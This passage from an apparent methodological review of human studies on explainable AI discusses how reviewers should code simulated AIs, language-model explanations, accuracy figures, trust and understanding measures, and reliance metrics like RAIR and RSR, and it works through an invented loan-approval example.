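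The share of simulated AIs is 32% in this review, compared with 17% among the 63 papers whose model type Lai and colleagues list. The difference may not mean that simulation has become more popular, because the newer review covers only studies that measure appropriate reliance. Researchers who study reactions to wrong advice have a particularly good reason to control when the advice is wrong.

Simulating the AI lets a researcher separate the effect of wrong advice from the difficulty of the case. A real loan model will mostly fail on unusual applications, which are probably hard for people too, so if participants do badly on them, the reason could be the wrong advice or the difficulty. With a simulated AI, the researcher can give half of the participants correct advice about an application and the other half wrong advice about the same one. Any difference beyond chance then comes from the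 advice. Lai and colleagues give examples of researchers who used simulation to adjust the AI's accuracy, choose the kind of error or compare styles of explanation. Simulation also made the fidelity experiment possible, because nobody could set the fidelity of a real model's explanations so exactly.

Scripted errors may not resemble real ones. If a real model often misjudges self-employed people because their income is irregular, an attentive loan officer could learn to distrust it in those cases. If the researcher spreads the errors randomly, there is no pattern to learn, and the study will probably underestimate what experienced users can do. The researcher may also script a sensible reason for a bad recommendation, whereas a real explanation method might highlight something absurd, such as the applicant's phone number, that would have made users suspicious.

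Lai and colleagues caution against simulation unless researchers can justify that it is close enough to the behaviour they want to study. This seems reasonable for claims about how a particular method performs in practice, but a simulated AI is often better for studying how people react to a specified kind of error.

Many studies fall between using an actual AI and simulating one. A researcher can train a real model and then choose which of its outputs participants see, for example 30 correct and 10 wrong ones. The model made these errors itself, but the researcher decided how often participants would see them. If the coding sheet offers only "actual" and "simulated", reviewers would code this as an actual AI, so they also need to record how the researchers selected the cases.

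### Explanations from language models

The newest reviews barely cover explanations generated by large language models. Mangold and colleagues searched in January 2024 and included papers up to 2023, and *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* also stops at January 2024. Mangold and colleagues include a few conversational examples, such as an AI-generated chat answer and chatbots that users could prompt for more information. But none of the 16 properties they define for coding systems and explanations distinguishes text written by a language model from text written by a person.

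Raees and Papangelis had a better chance to find such studies because they searched until December 2025. None of the models they name is a large generative one. Two of them, BERT and RoBERTa, are older language models that researchers mainly use to classify text. In their discussion of generative AI, they cite an experiment by Sunnie Kim et al. (2024) on how people respond when a language model expresses uncertainty. That experiment is not among the 22 studies, so the review understates how much work exists.

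Two of the studies from 2025 show how older categories can hide conversational systems. Ma et al. call their system "LLM-Empowered Deliberative AI" in the title, and He et al. tested a conversational XAI assistant. Raees and Papangelis coded both as feature-based and listed the model as regression in the first study and gradient boosting in the second. These codes may be correct for the underlying prediction and the information that people received, but someone looking for language models in the review's tables would not find either study.

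In the loan study, a regression model could make the recommendation while a language model explains it in conversation. Reviewers who want to code such a design would need to record at least three things:

- whether the system that wrote the explanation also made the recommendation
- whether the text was based on a calculated explanation, such as SHAP values, or only on the applicant's file
- whether all participants saw the same text, since a chatbot may answer each person differently

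The second point matters for fidelity. A language model that sees only the file may write that the applicant's income is too low, even if the regression model rejected the application because of the postcode. That sentence would seem more natural than a bar chart, but it would give the wrong reason for the model's decision. Older studies of bar charts and heatmaps can't show how easily people would notice this error.

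### Four kinds of accuracy

A paper may report that "the AI was 80% accurate" without specifying which of at least three kinds of accuracy it means. Readers also need to know the participants' own accuracy.

| Quantity | Meaning | Invented value for the loan study |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test data | Share of correct outputs on cases that the researchers kept out of the training data | 80% of 10,000 past applications |
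| Stated accuracy | The figure that the researchers tell participants | "This AI is right in 80% of cases" |
| AI accuracy in the cases shown | Share of correct advice among the cases that participants see | 24 of 40 applications, or 60% |
| Unaided human accuracy | Share of correct decisions that people make without the AI | 70% of the same 40 applications |

The first and third figures can differ by chance. If a model is right 80% of the time and the researcher draws 40 cases at random, the accuracy in those cases has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 40), or about 6 percentage points. In most such sets, the accuracy would be between about 68% and 92%. Researchers may also create a gap on purpose by adding cases the model gets wrong, because a very accurate model makes too few mistakes to show how people handle them.

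Participants may then be told one accuracy figure and experience another. Yin et al. studied this gap, and Lai et al. discuss it in their survey. In the loan study, someone who reads that the AI is "80%" accurate may follow its advice readily at first, then become suspicious after several obvious mistakes. Participants who see the same 40 cases without a stated accuracy might behave differently.

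Accuracy also doesn't show which kind of error a model makes. A loan model that approves too many bad applicants and one that rejects too many good ones can both be right in 80% of cases. Kocielnik et al. studied how people perceived two versions of a system that detects meeting requests in emails, one tuned to avoid false alarms and the other to avoid missing requests. A careful reviewer would record false positive and false negative rates separately where the papers report them.

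The reviews record little of this:

| Review | Test data | Stated accuracy | Cases shown | Unaided human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | Discussed, but no values listed | Lists five papers that tell participants the accuracy | Lists eight papers that vary the model's quality | Named as a baseline, but no values listed |
| Rong and colleagues | Not in the tables of models, designs and findings | Not in these tables | Not in these tables | Not in these tables |
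| Mangold and colleagues | No code among the defined concepts | No code | No code | No code |
| Raees and Papangelis | No column in the printed tables | No column, though one study examines its effect | No column | No column, though most studies collect the data |

Lai and colleagues come closest, but they record which papers state or vary the AI's accuracy, not what the accuracy was. Readers can't use their tables to find, for example, all studies in which the AI was right less than 70% of the time. Mangold and colleagues have a code for the system's perceived effectiveness, but a participant may think highly of an AI that is often wrong.

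Unaided human accuracy should be the easiest of the missing values to add. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants made a first decision before they saw the AI's advice (a sequential protocol). Their first decisions give their unaided accuracy on the same cases. In a concurrent protocol, where participants see the advice from the start, researchers need a separate group that works without the AI.

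For proxy tasks such as forward simulation, the AI's accuracy matters less, and the fidelity of the explanation is probably more important to record.

### The same effect can help or harm

In a decision task, the AI's accuracy on the cases shown can determine whether an explanation appears to work. Suppose participants in the loan study follow the AI's advice 80% of the time when it is correct and 70% of the time when it is wrong. An explanation makes them more inclined to follow the AI in general and raises both rates by 10 points, so they reject correct advice less often but also accept wrong advice more often.

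Let p be the share of cases in which the AI is right. There are only two options, approve and reject, so participants are correct whenever they follow correct advice or reject wrong advice. Without the explanation, their accuracy is

0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

With the explanation, it is

0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p.

The difference is 0.2p − 0.1, or 0.1(2p − 1).

| AI accuracy in the cases shown | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Change in points |
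|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 83% | +8 |
| 60% | 60% | 62% | +2 |
| 50% | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| 40% | 50% | 48% | −2 |

Participants respond to the explanation the same way in every row. But a researcher whose AI is right in 90% of cases would report that explanations improve decisions, and one whose AI is right in 40% would report that explanations make them worse. A reviewer who codes only the type of explanation and the result would think the two studies contradict each other.

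Suppose the AI is right in a proportion *p* of cases, and an explanation raises the rate at which people follow correct advice by *a* points and the rate at which they follow wrong advice by *b* points. Accuracy then changes by *ap* − *b*(1 − *p*) points. If *a* is 5 and *b* is 15, the explanation improves decisions only when the AI is right in more than 75% of cases. But if people follow correct advice 10 points more often and wrong advice 10 points less often, accuracy rises by 10 points whatever the value of *p*. Such an explanation helps people tell correct advice from wrong advice, and researchers can recognize it only if they report the results for each separately.

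The AI's accuracy also matters for interpreting published results. In Buçinca and colleagues' meal decision task, when the AI was wrong, people were right 15 percentage points more often with one type of explanation than with the other. Because the AI was wrong only a quarter of the time, this difference adds less than 4 points to overall accuracy. If the AI had been wrong half the time, the same difference would have added 7.5 points.

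The formula assumes that people follow the AI at the same rates regardless of how often it is right, but participants who notice many mistakes will probably start to ignore it. It also assumes that there are only two options, which isn't true of 10 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review. With three options, someone who rejects wrong advice can still choose the wrong alternative. If they pick the right one half the time, the explanation in the table above improves decisions whenever the AI is right in more than a third of cases.

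The results can also be compared with unaided human accuracy. Suppose people get 70% of the applications right on their own. When the AI is right in 60% of the cases shown, the explanation raises their accuracy from 60% to 62%, but they would do better without the AI. When the AI is right in 90%, they reach 83% with the explanation, which is better than working alone but worse than copying the AI. Rong and colleagues say human-AI collaboration aims to outperform both the person and the AI alone, and neither result would meet that aim. A review that records only an improvement over advice without explanations would count both as successes.

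If the original papers report how often participants followed correct advice and how often they followed wrong advice, reviewers can avoid much of this confusion by recalculating each study's result for a common AI accuracy, such as 75%, though people might have behaved differently at that accuracy. Where a paper gives only overall accuracy, reviewers should at least record the AI's accuracy in the cases shown, so that a meta-analyst can later test whether it explains differences between studies.

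## Recording what was measured: trust, understanding, usability and performance

Besides the explanation and the AI's accuracy, reviewers need to record what the researchers measured. "Explanations helped" could mean that participants in the loan study made more correct decisions, or only that they felt better informed. Reviewers differ in how they group these outcomes, and the questionnaires used to measure them vary even more.

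### Four groups of outcomes

Rong and colleagues sort outcomes into trust, understanding, usability and the joint performance of the person and the AI. The table shows how many of their 97 papers they list in each group. A paper can be in several groups.

| Group | Papers | Common measures | Example from the loan study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 31 | Questionnaires, agreement with the AI | "I trust the system's recommendations" |
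| Understanding | 44 | Ratings, tests | Predicting what the AI will recommend |
| Usability | 48 | Ratings of workload, satisfaction or helpfulness, finding faults in the model | "How mentally demanding was the task?" |
| Performance | 20 | Share of correct decisions, time | 30 of 40 applications judged correctly |

The trust group combines an attitude, trusting the AI, with a behaviour, agreeing with it. A loan officer may agree with the AI because she had already reached the same conclusion, so agreement is better classed as reliance.

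Usability is the broadest group. Researchers often measure workload with NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on how demanding a task feels, but Abdul et al. timed how long people took to memorize an explanation. The group also includes 15 papers on detecting undesired model behaviour, where the outcome may be the number of bugs participants find or how fair they think the model is. Performance usually means the share of correct decisions, although Paleja et al. used completion time and a chess study used the percentage of games won.

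For understanding, Rong and colleagues list 22 papers that asked people how well they understood the model and 25 that tested them. (Another group of papers examined whether people understood the explanation itself.) Besides forward simulation (predicting the model's output), the tests include:

- **Relative simulation:** Which of these three applicants will the model score highest?
- **Counterfactual simulation:** Change this application so that the model approves it.
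- **Feature importance query:** Which of these facts does the model use?
- **Marginal effects query:** Does a higher income make approval more likely?
- **Failure prediction:** What will the model recommend for this applicant, whom it misjudges?

Tests of understanding can give different results. Arora et al. found differences with a counterfactual task that they had not found with forward simulation. It therefore makes sense to record which test a study used, not only that it measured "objective understanding".

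### One rating under three schemes

Kim and colleagues divide outcomes into 30 components of a meaningful explanation. Eleven describe the explanation itself, such as whether it is sufficient or actionable. Another 17 concern the interaction with the AI, such as whether the explanation makes the system seem more trustworthy or the work less demanding. The last two are task performance and the discovery of new insights.

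Mangold and colleagues define 19 metrics at three levels: the system, the explanation and the user. They divide the system metrics into affection (which includes trust), cognition, usability and interpretability. The user metrics include decision time and domain expertise. Participants have their domain expertise before the study begins, so not all 19 metrics are outcomes.

Suppose participants in the loan study rate the statement "The explanation helped me understand why the AI rejected this application." Rong and colleagues would classify this as subjective understanding, since they give a nearly identical statement as an example. Mangold and colleagues would code it as explanation usefulness, which they define as how useful people find the explanations for understanding the system. In Kim and colleagues' scheme, it could be either the usefulness of the explanation or the understanding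 of the system, which belong to different dimensions.

The table adds two outcomes for comparison.

| Outcome | Rong and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Mangold and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rating above | Understanding | Explanation quality or interaction | Explanation usefulness |
| Score in forward simulation | Understanding | Interaction (understanding the system) | Mental model or user task performance |
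| Time needed for a decision | Performance | Performance | User task performance |

The schemes classify decision time the same way but differ on understanding. Mangold and colleagues define understandability as the *perceived* ease of understanding a system, so test scores don't belong in that category. The reviews' counts for "understanding" are therefore comparable only where their definitions match.

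Kim and colleagues split what others call trust into six components, including belief in the system's competence, honesty and benevolence. They code a study that asks a single question about trust as "trust in the AI system", but they code a study that measures the same attitude with a longer questionnaire by McKnight et al. under four other components. They count 46 studies that measured trust in the AI system, so the number that measured trust in the broader sense may be higher.

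Performance is easier to compare across the two reviews. It was an outcome in 19 of Kim and colleagues' 73 papers (26%) and 20 of Rong and colleagues' 97 (21%). These shares are close even though only Kim and colleagues used search terms that favoured studies of trust and understanding. In both sets of papers, most researchers did not measure whether explanations improve what people and AI achieve together.

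Only 26 of the 65 papers that Mangold and colleagues reviewed had participants assess how useful or satisfying the explanation was. In the other studies, participants who liked the system may have done so without reading the explanations.

### Trust without a definition

In *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021) reviewed 83 papers published between 2005 and January 2021. They searched the ACM library for experiments on trust in AI advice, with or without explanations, including those with robots and automated vehicles. Only 22 of the papers (27%) define trust, and they use 11 different definitions.

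The most common definition of trust, by Lee and See, appears in 10 papers. It describes trust as an attitude in which someone expects an agent to help them reach a goal, although the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Vereschak and colleagues derive three elements of trust from the definitions they found: vulnerability, positive expectations and attitude. Only 3 of the 11 definitions mention vulnerability.

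The definition affects how researchers should design experiments. If participants in the loan study receive a flat payment and face no consequences for approving a bad loan, they aren't vulnerable, so Vereschak and colleagues would say the study measures confidence, not trust. If a bank requires its officers to follow the AI, they may do so without trusting it.

Participants had nothing at stake in 12 studies. Most researchers who created a risk used virtual consequences, such as lost points or a simulated accident, which may not feel real. Participants in one simulated emergency evacuation rated its credibility at 1.5 out of 7.

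This is a strict standard, and a designer may reasonably want to know whether people have confidence in a film recommender. In that case, the researcher should call the measure confidence rather than trust, and a reviewer should record whether participants had anything to lose.

It is unclear whether researchers define trust more often now, because neither Kim and colleagues nor Mangold and colleagues give a comparable count in their results on trust. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) names competing definitions of what to evaluate as one reason the field has no common framework, but cites an earlier review for this claim.

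Mangold and colleagues define trust as "Users' reliance that the system and its output is accurate", and they count both attitudes and behaviour. They acknowledge that grouping trust with reliance may lose information. So even a review from 2025 can blur the distinction that Vereschak and colleagues wanted researchers to make.

### Self-made scales and missing questions

The reviews use different measures of how carefully researchers choose their questionnaires:

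| Review | What the reviewers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vereschak and colleagues, 2021 | Papers with a trust questionnaire that ask only one question | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Vereschak and colleagues, 2021 | Papers with a longer trust questionnaire that change the original | 19 of 32 (59%) |
| Rong and colleagues, 2022 | Papers with a trust questionnaire that use a self-made one | 9 of 19 (47%) |
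| Kim and colleagues, 2024 | Papers that use no questionnaire or framework shared with another paper in the corpus | 54 of 73 (74%) |
| Mangold and colleagues, 2025 | Trust questionnaires without any validated questions | 24 of 28 (86%) |

The reviews counted different things, so their percentages don't show a decline over time. Kim and colleagues' 74%, for example, includes papers that adapted an existing measure if no other paper in the corpus used it. Only Mangold and colleagues counted validated questionnaires, meaning those that earlier research had tested to see whether the questions measure what they are supposed to. A smaller share of questionnaires was validated for satisfaction with explanations (1 of 15) and transparency (none of 7) than for trust.

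Five of the nine self-made questionnaires in Rong and colleagues' review consist of one statement, such as "I trust the system's recommendation". Someone who agrees may mean that the system is usually right or that they would let it decide alone, and a single rating doesn't show which. With several statements, researchers can at least check whether the answers are consistent. But a single statement is quick to rate, so researchers can repeat it after every decision to see how trust changes. Vereschak and colleagues consider it an open question whether single items capture trust as well as other measures do.

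Results from studies that use the same established questionnaire may not be comparable. Four papers in Kim and colleagues' corpus use the Explanation Satisfaction Scale by Hoffman et al., which originally had nine questions with three answer options each. Two of the papers use eight questions with five options, and one uses five questions with seven options. The fourth doesn't specify the questions or the options. A table that lists only the name of the scale would not show these differences.

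None of these reviews gives an overall figure for how often the questions are unavailable. The closest figure is from Vereschak and colleagues, who found that 8 of the 32 papers with longer questionnaires (25%) changed the original without reporting how. Kim and colleagues describe one paper that doesn't say which questions it took from a trust scale, and another whose borrowed questions they couldn't find in the published materials. A reviewer can code such a study only by the name the researchers gave their measure.

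A more informative example is *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), which used TXAI, a trust scale for explainable AI that Hoffman et al. assembled from earlier scales and Perrig et al. later validated. Trust ratings averaged 3.99 out of 5 with full explanations and 3.41 with the least explanation. The researchers also analysed each of the scale's seven questions separately.

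One question is whether the system can do the task better than a novice. Someone could agree that it can and still refuse to let it approve their code, so the question measures belief in the system's competence more than trust as Vereschak and colleagues understand it. The results are available for each question, so readers who share this concern can look at the other six.

### What people say and what they can do

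Rong and colleagues conclude that explanations improve how well people *feel* they understand a model, while the results for *tested* understanding are mixed. They list papers that compared explanations with no explanations and divide them into two columns. Counting each paper once per column gives these totals:

| Outcome | Positive | Not positive or mixed | Papers in both columns |
|---|---|---|---|
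| Felt understanding | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Tested understanding | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Trust | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Performance | 9 | 3 | 1 |

A paper can appear in both columns if it tested several explanations or kinds of data. For instance, Hase and Bansal found that LIME helped people predict a model's output for tabular data but not for text.

The contrast between felt and tested understanding comes mainly from comparing different papers, which used different tasks and participants. Only three papers are in both rows. In one, by Wang and Yin, explanations improved both kinds of understanding, and in another they improved neither. In the third, by Cheng et al., people did better on the test when they could see how the model worked but didn't feel that they understood it better, which is the opposite of the overall pattern.

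Chromik et al. provide more direct evidence that people overestimate their understanding. When participants were asked to apply what they had learned about a model, they consistently lowered their ratings of their own understanding. Psychologists use the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for laypeople's tendency to think they understand complex systems better than they do. In the loan study, someone who reads "missed payments: strong influence" may feel well informed until the researcher asks whether one missed payment five years ago would be enough for a rejection.

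The order of the questions matters because participants who rate their understanding after a test will probably give lower ratings than those who rate it beforehand, even if the explanations are equally good. A reviewer should record the order where the paper reports it.

Ratings alone are still common in new work. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised perceived understanding of charts about AI from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and perceived trust from 3.76 to 4.01. These results fit the pattern for perceived understanding, but they don't show whether participants could use what they had read. In Rong and colleagues' review, only nine of the 38 papers that measured people's understanding of a model used both ratings and tests.

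People's stated trust can also differ from their behaviour. In one medical study, explanations made people follow the AI's suggestions more often but did not significantly change how much they said they trusted it. Rong and colleagues count this study as positive in their text and as mixed in their table. In another study, people said they trusted the model but did not really follow its advice. Rong and colleagues recommend measuring both stated trust and behaviour, which seems right as long as researchers don't average the two into a single trust score.

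Felt understanding is still worth measuring, because a loan officer who feels she doesn't understand a system may stop using it even when it would have helped her. But her feeling that she understands the system is weak evidence that she can predict what it will do.

### Counting positive papers

A count of positive papers shows which comparisons researchers have tried and that the results vary, which is enough to refute a claim such as "explanations always increase trust". But the positive column alone can mislead, since it has eight papers each for felt and tested understanding, and the two outcomes differ only in the other column.

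Even with both columns, a reviewer can tell little about how large an effect is or whether it really varies between studies. Suppose explanations raise the average loan score by 2 points in every study, as in the earlier example. A study with 30 people in each of two groups has only about a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, so about five out of ten such studies would find one. A reviewer who counts them would call the evidence mixed, although the explanations work equally well in all ten. With about 150 people per group, nearly all ten studies would find a significant difference.

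The nine-to-nine result for trust could have arisen this way, or because explanations increase trust only in some situations, and the count doesn't show which.

Positive results can also be due to chance. If explanations have no effect and a researcher tests five unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level, the probability of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Papers that test many outcomes therefore have more chances to be counted as positive, and researchers may be more likely to publish those with a positive result.

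The second column counts an explanation as "not positive" whether it did harm or was tested in a study too small to assess it. For example, Smith-Renner et al. found that highlighting important words lowered people's trust and satisfaction, and this study is in the same column as studies that found no significant difference.

It isn't always clear what a positive result is, either. Rong and colleagues write that an effective explanation can raise or lower perceived fairness, because it should reveal whether a model is fair. But they count higher perceived fairness as positive in their table. If the loan model discriminates against applicants from certain postcodes, an explanation that makes it seem fair has failed. Likewise, more trust is not an improvement if the AI is often wrong.

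Finally, the table includes only 17 of the 31 papers that measured trust. Many papers in the review compare types of explanation with each other, which can show which type did best but not whether any of them is better than no explanation.

Kim and colleagues also found mixed results among the studies in their corpus that compared explanations with no explanations. Some studies found a benefit, some found none, and in others the benefit depended on the outcome, the users or the type of explanation. Kim and colleagues point out that two studies of the same explanation method may disagree only because the researchers defined and measured trust differently. To check this, readers need each study's exact questions, the size of the difference and its margin of error.

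## Recording reliance: definitions that give different answers

Reliance is behaviour, so researchers can count it instead of asking people about it. Self-reports measure it only roughly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI correlated only 0.43 with how often they followed its advice. Counting requires a definition, and researchers use several. In the example below, over-reliance is 70%, 40% or 10%, depending on the definition.

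### Eight combinations and three views

In a loan study, participants might judge each application on their own, then see the AI's recommendation, then make a final decision. The initial judgment, the recommendation and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis found three ways of judging these combinations: the traditional, appropriateness and dominance views.

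The table applies the labels from the April 2026 review to 100 invented decisions. The AI is right in 80 of them. Participants start right and stay right in 50 of those, and start wrong in the other 30, switching to the correct answer in 15. The AI is wrong in the remaining 20 decisions. Participants start right in 10 of those and keep their answer in 6. In the other 10, they start wrong and don't change their answer.

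| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Decisions | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 50 | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | No label | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 15 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
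| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 15 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | No label | Detrimental reliance |

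Ten of the 22 studies take the traditional view, which compares only the advice with the final decision. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Every correct final decision counts as appropriate reliance, so the share of appropriate reliance equals the final accuracy, here 71%.

Another ten studies take the appropriateness view, which Schemmer et al. introduced in 2023. It covers only the 40 decisions in which either the participant or the AI was right at first, but not both. Schemmer et al. object that the traditional measures don't show whether people recognized good advice or merely happened to agree with the AI.

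The remaining two studies use the dominance view, which Cabitza et al. proposed, also in 2023, to examine whether a technology's influence helps or harms people's decisions. In this view, "over-reliance" covers every switch to the AI's answer, even one that corrects a mistake.

In the example, 14 decisions are over-reliance in the traditional view and 19 in the dominance view. The closest label in the appropriateness view, incorrect AI reliance, applies to only 4. If a reviewer copies the word "over-reliance" from a paper without its definition, readers can't tell which kinds of decisions it covers.

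The labels also fit two-option tasks best. When there are more options, someone can reject wrong advice and still choose another wrong answer. The table would label this over-reliance, although the person didn't rely on the AI. For tasks with more than two options, reviewers need to know whether the final answer matched the advice as well as whether it was right.

Morrison et al. extended the appropriateness view to cases where the AI's advice is correct but its explanation is not, or vice versa. Recording whether the explanation was correct doubles the number of combinations to 16.

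### Formulas and how often studies use them

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas by Schemmer et al. for relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). RAIR shows how often people correct their own mistakes after good advice:

RAIR = wrong first decisions that people correct after correct advice / all wrong first decisions followed by correct advice = 15 / 30 = 50%

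RSR shows how often people who are right resist bad advice:

RSR = right first decisions that people keep despite wrong advice / all right first decisions followed by wrong advice = 6 / 10 = 60%

The next table compares them with other common measures. The last column shows how many of the 22 studies use each measure, according to Raees and Papangelis.

| Measure | Formula | Example | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
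| Accuracy | Right final decisions / all decisions | 71 / 100 = 71% | 16 |
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the advice / all decisions | 79 / 100 = 79% | 8 |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer / first decisions that differ from the advice | 19 / 40 = 47.5% | 8 |
| Over-reliance | Wrong advice that people follow / all wrong advice | 14 / 20 = 70% | 13 |
| Under-reliance | Correct advice that people reject / all correct advice | 15 / 80 = 19% | 8 |
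| RAIR | See above | 15 / 30 = 50% | 10 |
| RSR | See above | 6 / 10 = 60% | 9 |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | Right final decisions / all decisions, counting only cases where the first decision differs from the advice | 21 / 40 = 52.5% | 5 |

The reviewers' own list contains only seven studies for the switch fraction, so the eight may be a counting error.

The agreement and switch fractions measure how often people follow the AI, but not whether they should. Agreement of 79% could be good or bad, depending on which recommendations people accepted.

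Definitions of over-reliance differ in their denominator and in whether they count the 10 cases in which the participant and the AI were both wrong from the start. If these cases count, participants accepted 14 of 20 pieces of wrong advice, or 70%. If only participants who started right can over-rely, the figure is 4 of 10, or 40%, which equals 100% minus the RSR. The appendix of the April 2026 review has a third formula, which divides the same 4 decisions by all 40 initial disagreements and gives 10%. This formula doesn't match the review's main text, which defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice.

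The first two figures are each justified for a different purpose. A bank that wants to know how often its staff let the AI's mistakes through should include the 10 cases, since those applicants get a wrong decision too. A researcher who wants to know how much harm the advice causes should leave them out, because the participants would have been wrong anyway. The 10% figure is harder to justify because it falls whenever people disagree with correct advice more often, even if they handle wrong advice as before.

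Under-reliance has the same problem. Participants rejected 15 pieces of correct advice, which is 19% of all correct advice but 50% of the cases in which they needed it.

Comparing studies is difficult even when each defines its measures clearly. Only two of the 22 studies in the reviewers' list report both over-reliance and RAIR. Most of the others report one or the other, so readers need the original data to compare their results. Five studies report over-reliance but not under-reliance, which can make a bad intervention look good. For example, an explanation so confusing that everybody ignored the AI would reduce over-reliance, in the traditional sense, among people who can do the task alone.

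### Reading RAIR and RSR together

RAIR and RSR make most sense together. Someone who settled every disagreement with the AI by tossing a coin would have an expected RAIR and RSR of 50% each. The participants in the example, with an RAIR of 50% and an RSR of 60%, were only slightly better than chance at telling when the AI was right. They followed it in 50% of the disagreements in which it was right and in 40% of those in which it was wrong.

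Reporting both measures can also reveal a trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had a RAIR 0.3% to 32.9% higher than people who saw feature-based explanations (99% confidence interval), but an RSR 1.0% to 24.6% lower than people who saw no explanations (95% confidence interval). The examples apparently made people more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. The size of the trade-off is uncertain because the intervals are wide and the two comparisons use different baselines.

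A single overall figure can hide such a pattern. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that natural-language explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. However, participants did not override wrong advice more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%), and the estimated difference was too imprecise to rule out a noticeable drop. The paper warns against interpreting the gain as a better ability to tell right advice from wrong, since the overall figure can rise simply because people follow a mostly correct AI more often.

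The main weakness of RAIR and RSR is that they can depend on very few decisions. In the example, the RSR is calculated from only 10 of the 100 decisions. Even if these were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 31% to 83%. The problem is worse for individual participants. Someone who judges 10 applications may get wrong advice on two of them and have initially been right on only one of those two, so their RSR can only be 0% or 100%. Someone who was initially wrong on both has no RSR. Researchers then have to exclude that person, assign a value or pool everyone's decisions, and this choice can change the result. Reviewers should record which option each study used.

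### What a concurrent protocol cannot show

To calculate RAIR or RSR, a researcher needs to know what each participant thought before seeing the advice, which requires a sequential protocol. In the example, a concurrent protocol would give the researcher only four totals: 65 acceptances and 15 rejections of correct advice, and 14 acceptances and 6 rejections of wrong advice.

These totals are enough to calculate accuracy, agreement and the traditional versions of over-reliance and under-reliance. But very different behaviour can produce the same totals. Compare the participants in the example with a more skilled group who ignore the AI completely:

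| | Participants in the example | Participants who ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right first decisions when the AI is right | 50 of 80 | 65 of 80 |
| Right first decisions when the AI is wrong | 10 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Final accuracy | 71% | 71% |
| Agreement | 79% | 79% |
| Traditional over-reliance | 70% | 70% |
| RAIR | 50% | 0% |
| RSR | 60% | 100% |

In a concurrent study, the two groups would look identical. People who never looked at the AI's advice would have an "over-reliance" of 70%, because they happened to make the same mistakes as the AI.

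A randomly assigned group without AI can solve part of this problem. On average, that group would be right in 50 of the 80 cases where the AI is right and in 10 of the 20 where it is wrong. With concurrent advice, the figures would be 65 and 6 if people behaved as in the example. The researcher could conclude that correct advice led to 15 more right decisions and wrong advice to 4 fewer. These are net changes, so if correct advice helped some participants and confused others, the researcher would see only the difference. But the researcher can measure the effect of the advice this way without asking anyone for a first answer.

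### How common the protocols are

Gomez, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Designing AI Support for Human Involvement in AI-assisted Decision Making*, examined 105 papers to see how people and AI interact. They searched five databases for work published between 2013 and June 2023 and left out proxy tasks. Some studies offered several ways of interacting, so the reviewers coded 131 sequences of steps and grouped them into patterns, with some sequences able to fit more than one. The right-hand column of the table shows how the reliance measures above would apply.

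| Pattern | Sequences | Which reliance measures work |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first: advice appears with the task (concurrent) | 67 | Accuracy, agreement, traditional over-reliance and under-reliance |
| AI-follow: advice appears after a first decision (sequential) | 28 | All of them |
| Request-driven: people ask for advice or an explanation | 25 | Depends on whether people decide before asking |
| Secondary: the AI gives related information but no solution | 16 | None directly, since there is no recommendation to follow |
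| Delegation: the person or the AI decides who handles a case | 9 | Share of cases that people hand over |
| User-guided adjustment: people change the AI's output or information | 9 | Depends on which version of the advice counts |
| AI-guided dialogue: the AI asks for information before it answers | 6 | Depends on whether people decide before the advice |

Concurrent advice was more than twice as common as sequential advice. In some delegation studies, people handed over a case without seeing the AI's answer. They relied on the AI but had no advice to judge, so a reviewer shouldn't classify such a study under any of the eight combinations.

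Among 55 reliance experiments, Schaschek and colleagues counted 26 with advice "before manifestation", 29 with advice after it and one with advice during it. These add up to 56, so one experiment fits two categories. "Manifestation" apparently means the participant's own decision. If so, giving advice before the decision is almost as common as giving it after.

Raees and Papangelis counted 4 studies with a concurrent protocol besides the 20 sequential ones, and some papers used both. They describe two-stage decisions as a standard in recent research. That may be true of research on appropriate reliance, but their inclusion rule favours sequential studies because several of the accepted measures require a first decision. The broader review by Gomez and colleagues is therefore better evidence of how researchers usually present advice, at least up to mid-2023.

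### How a first answer may change behaviour

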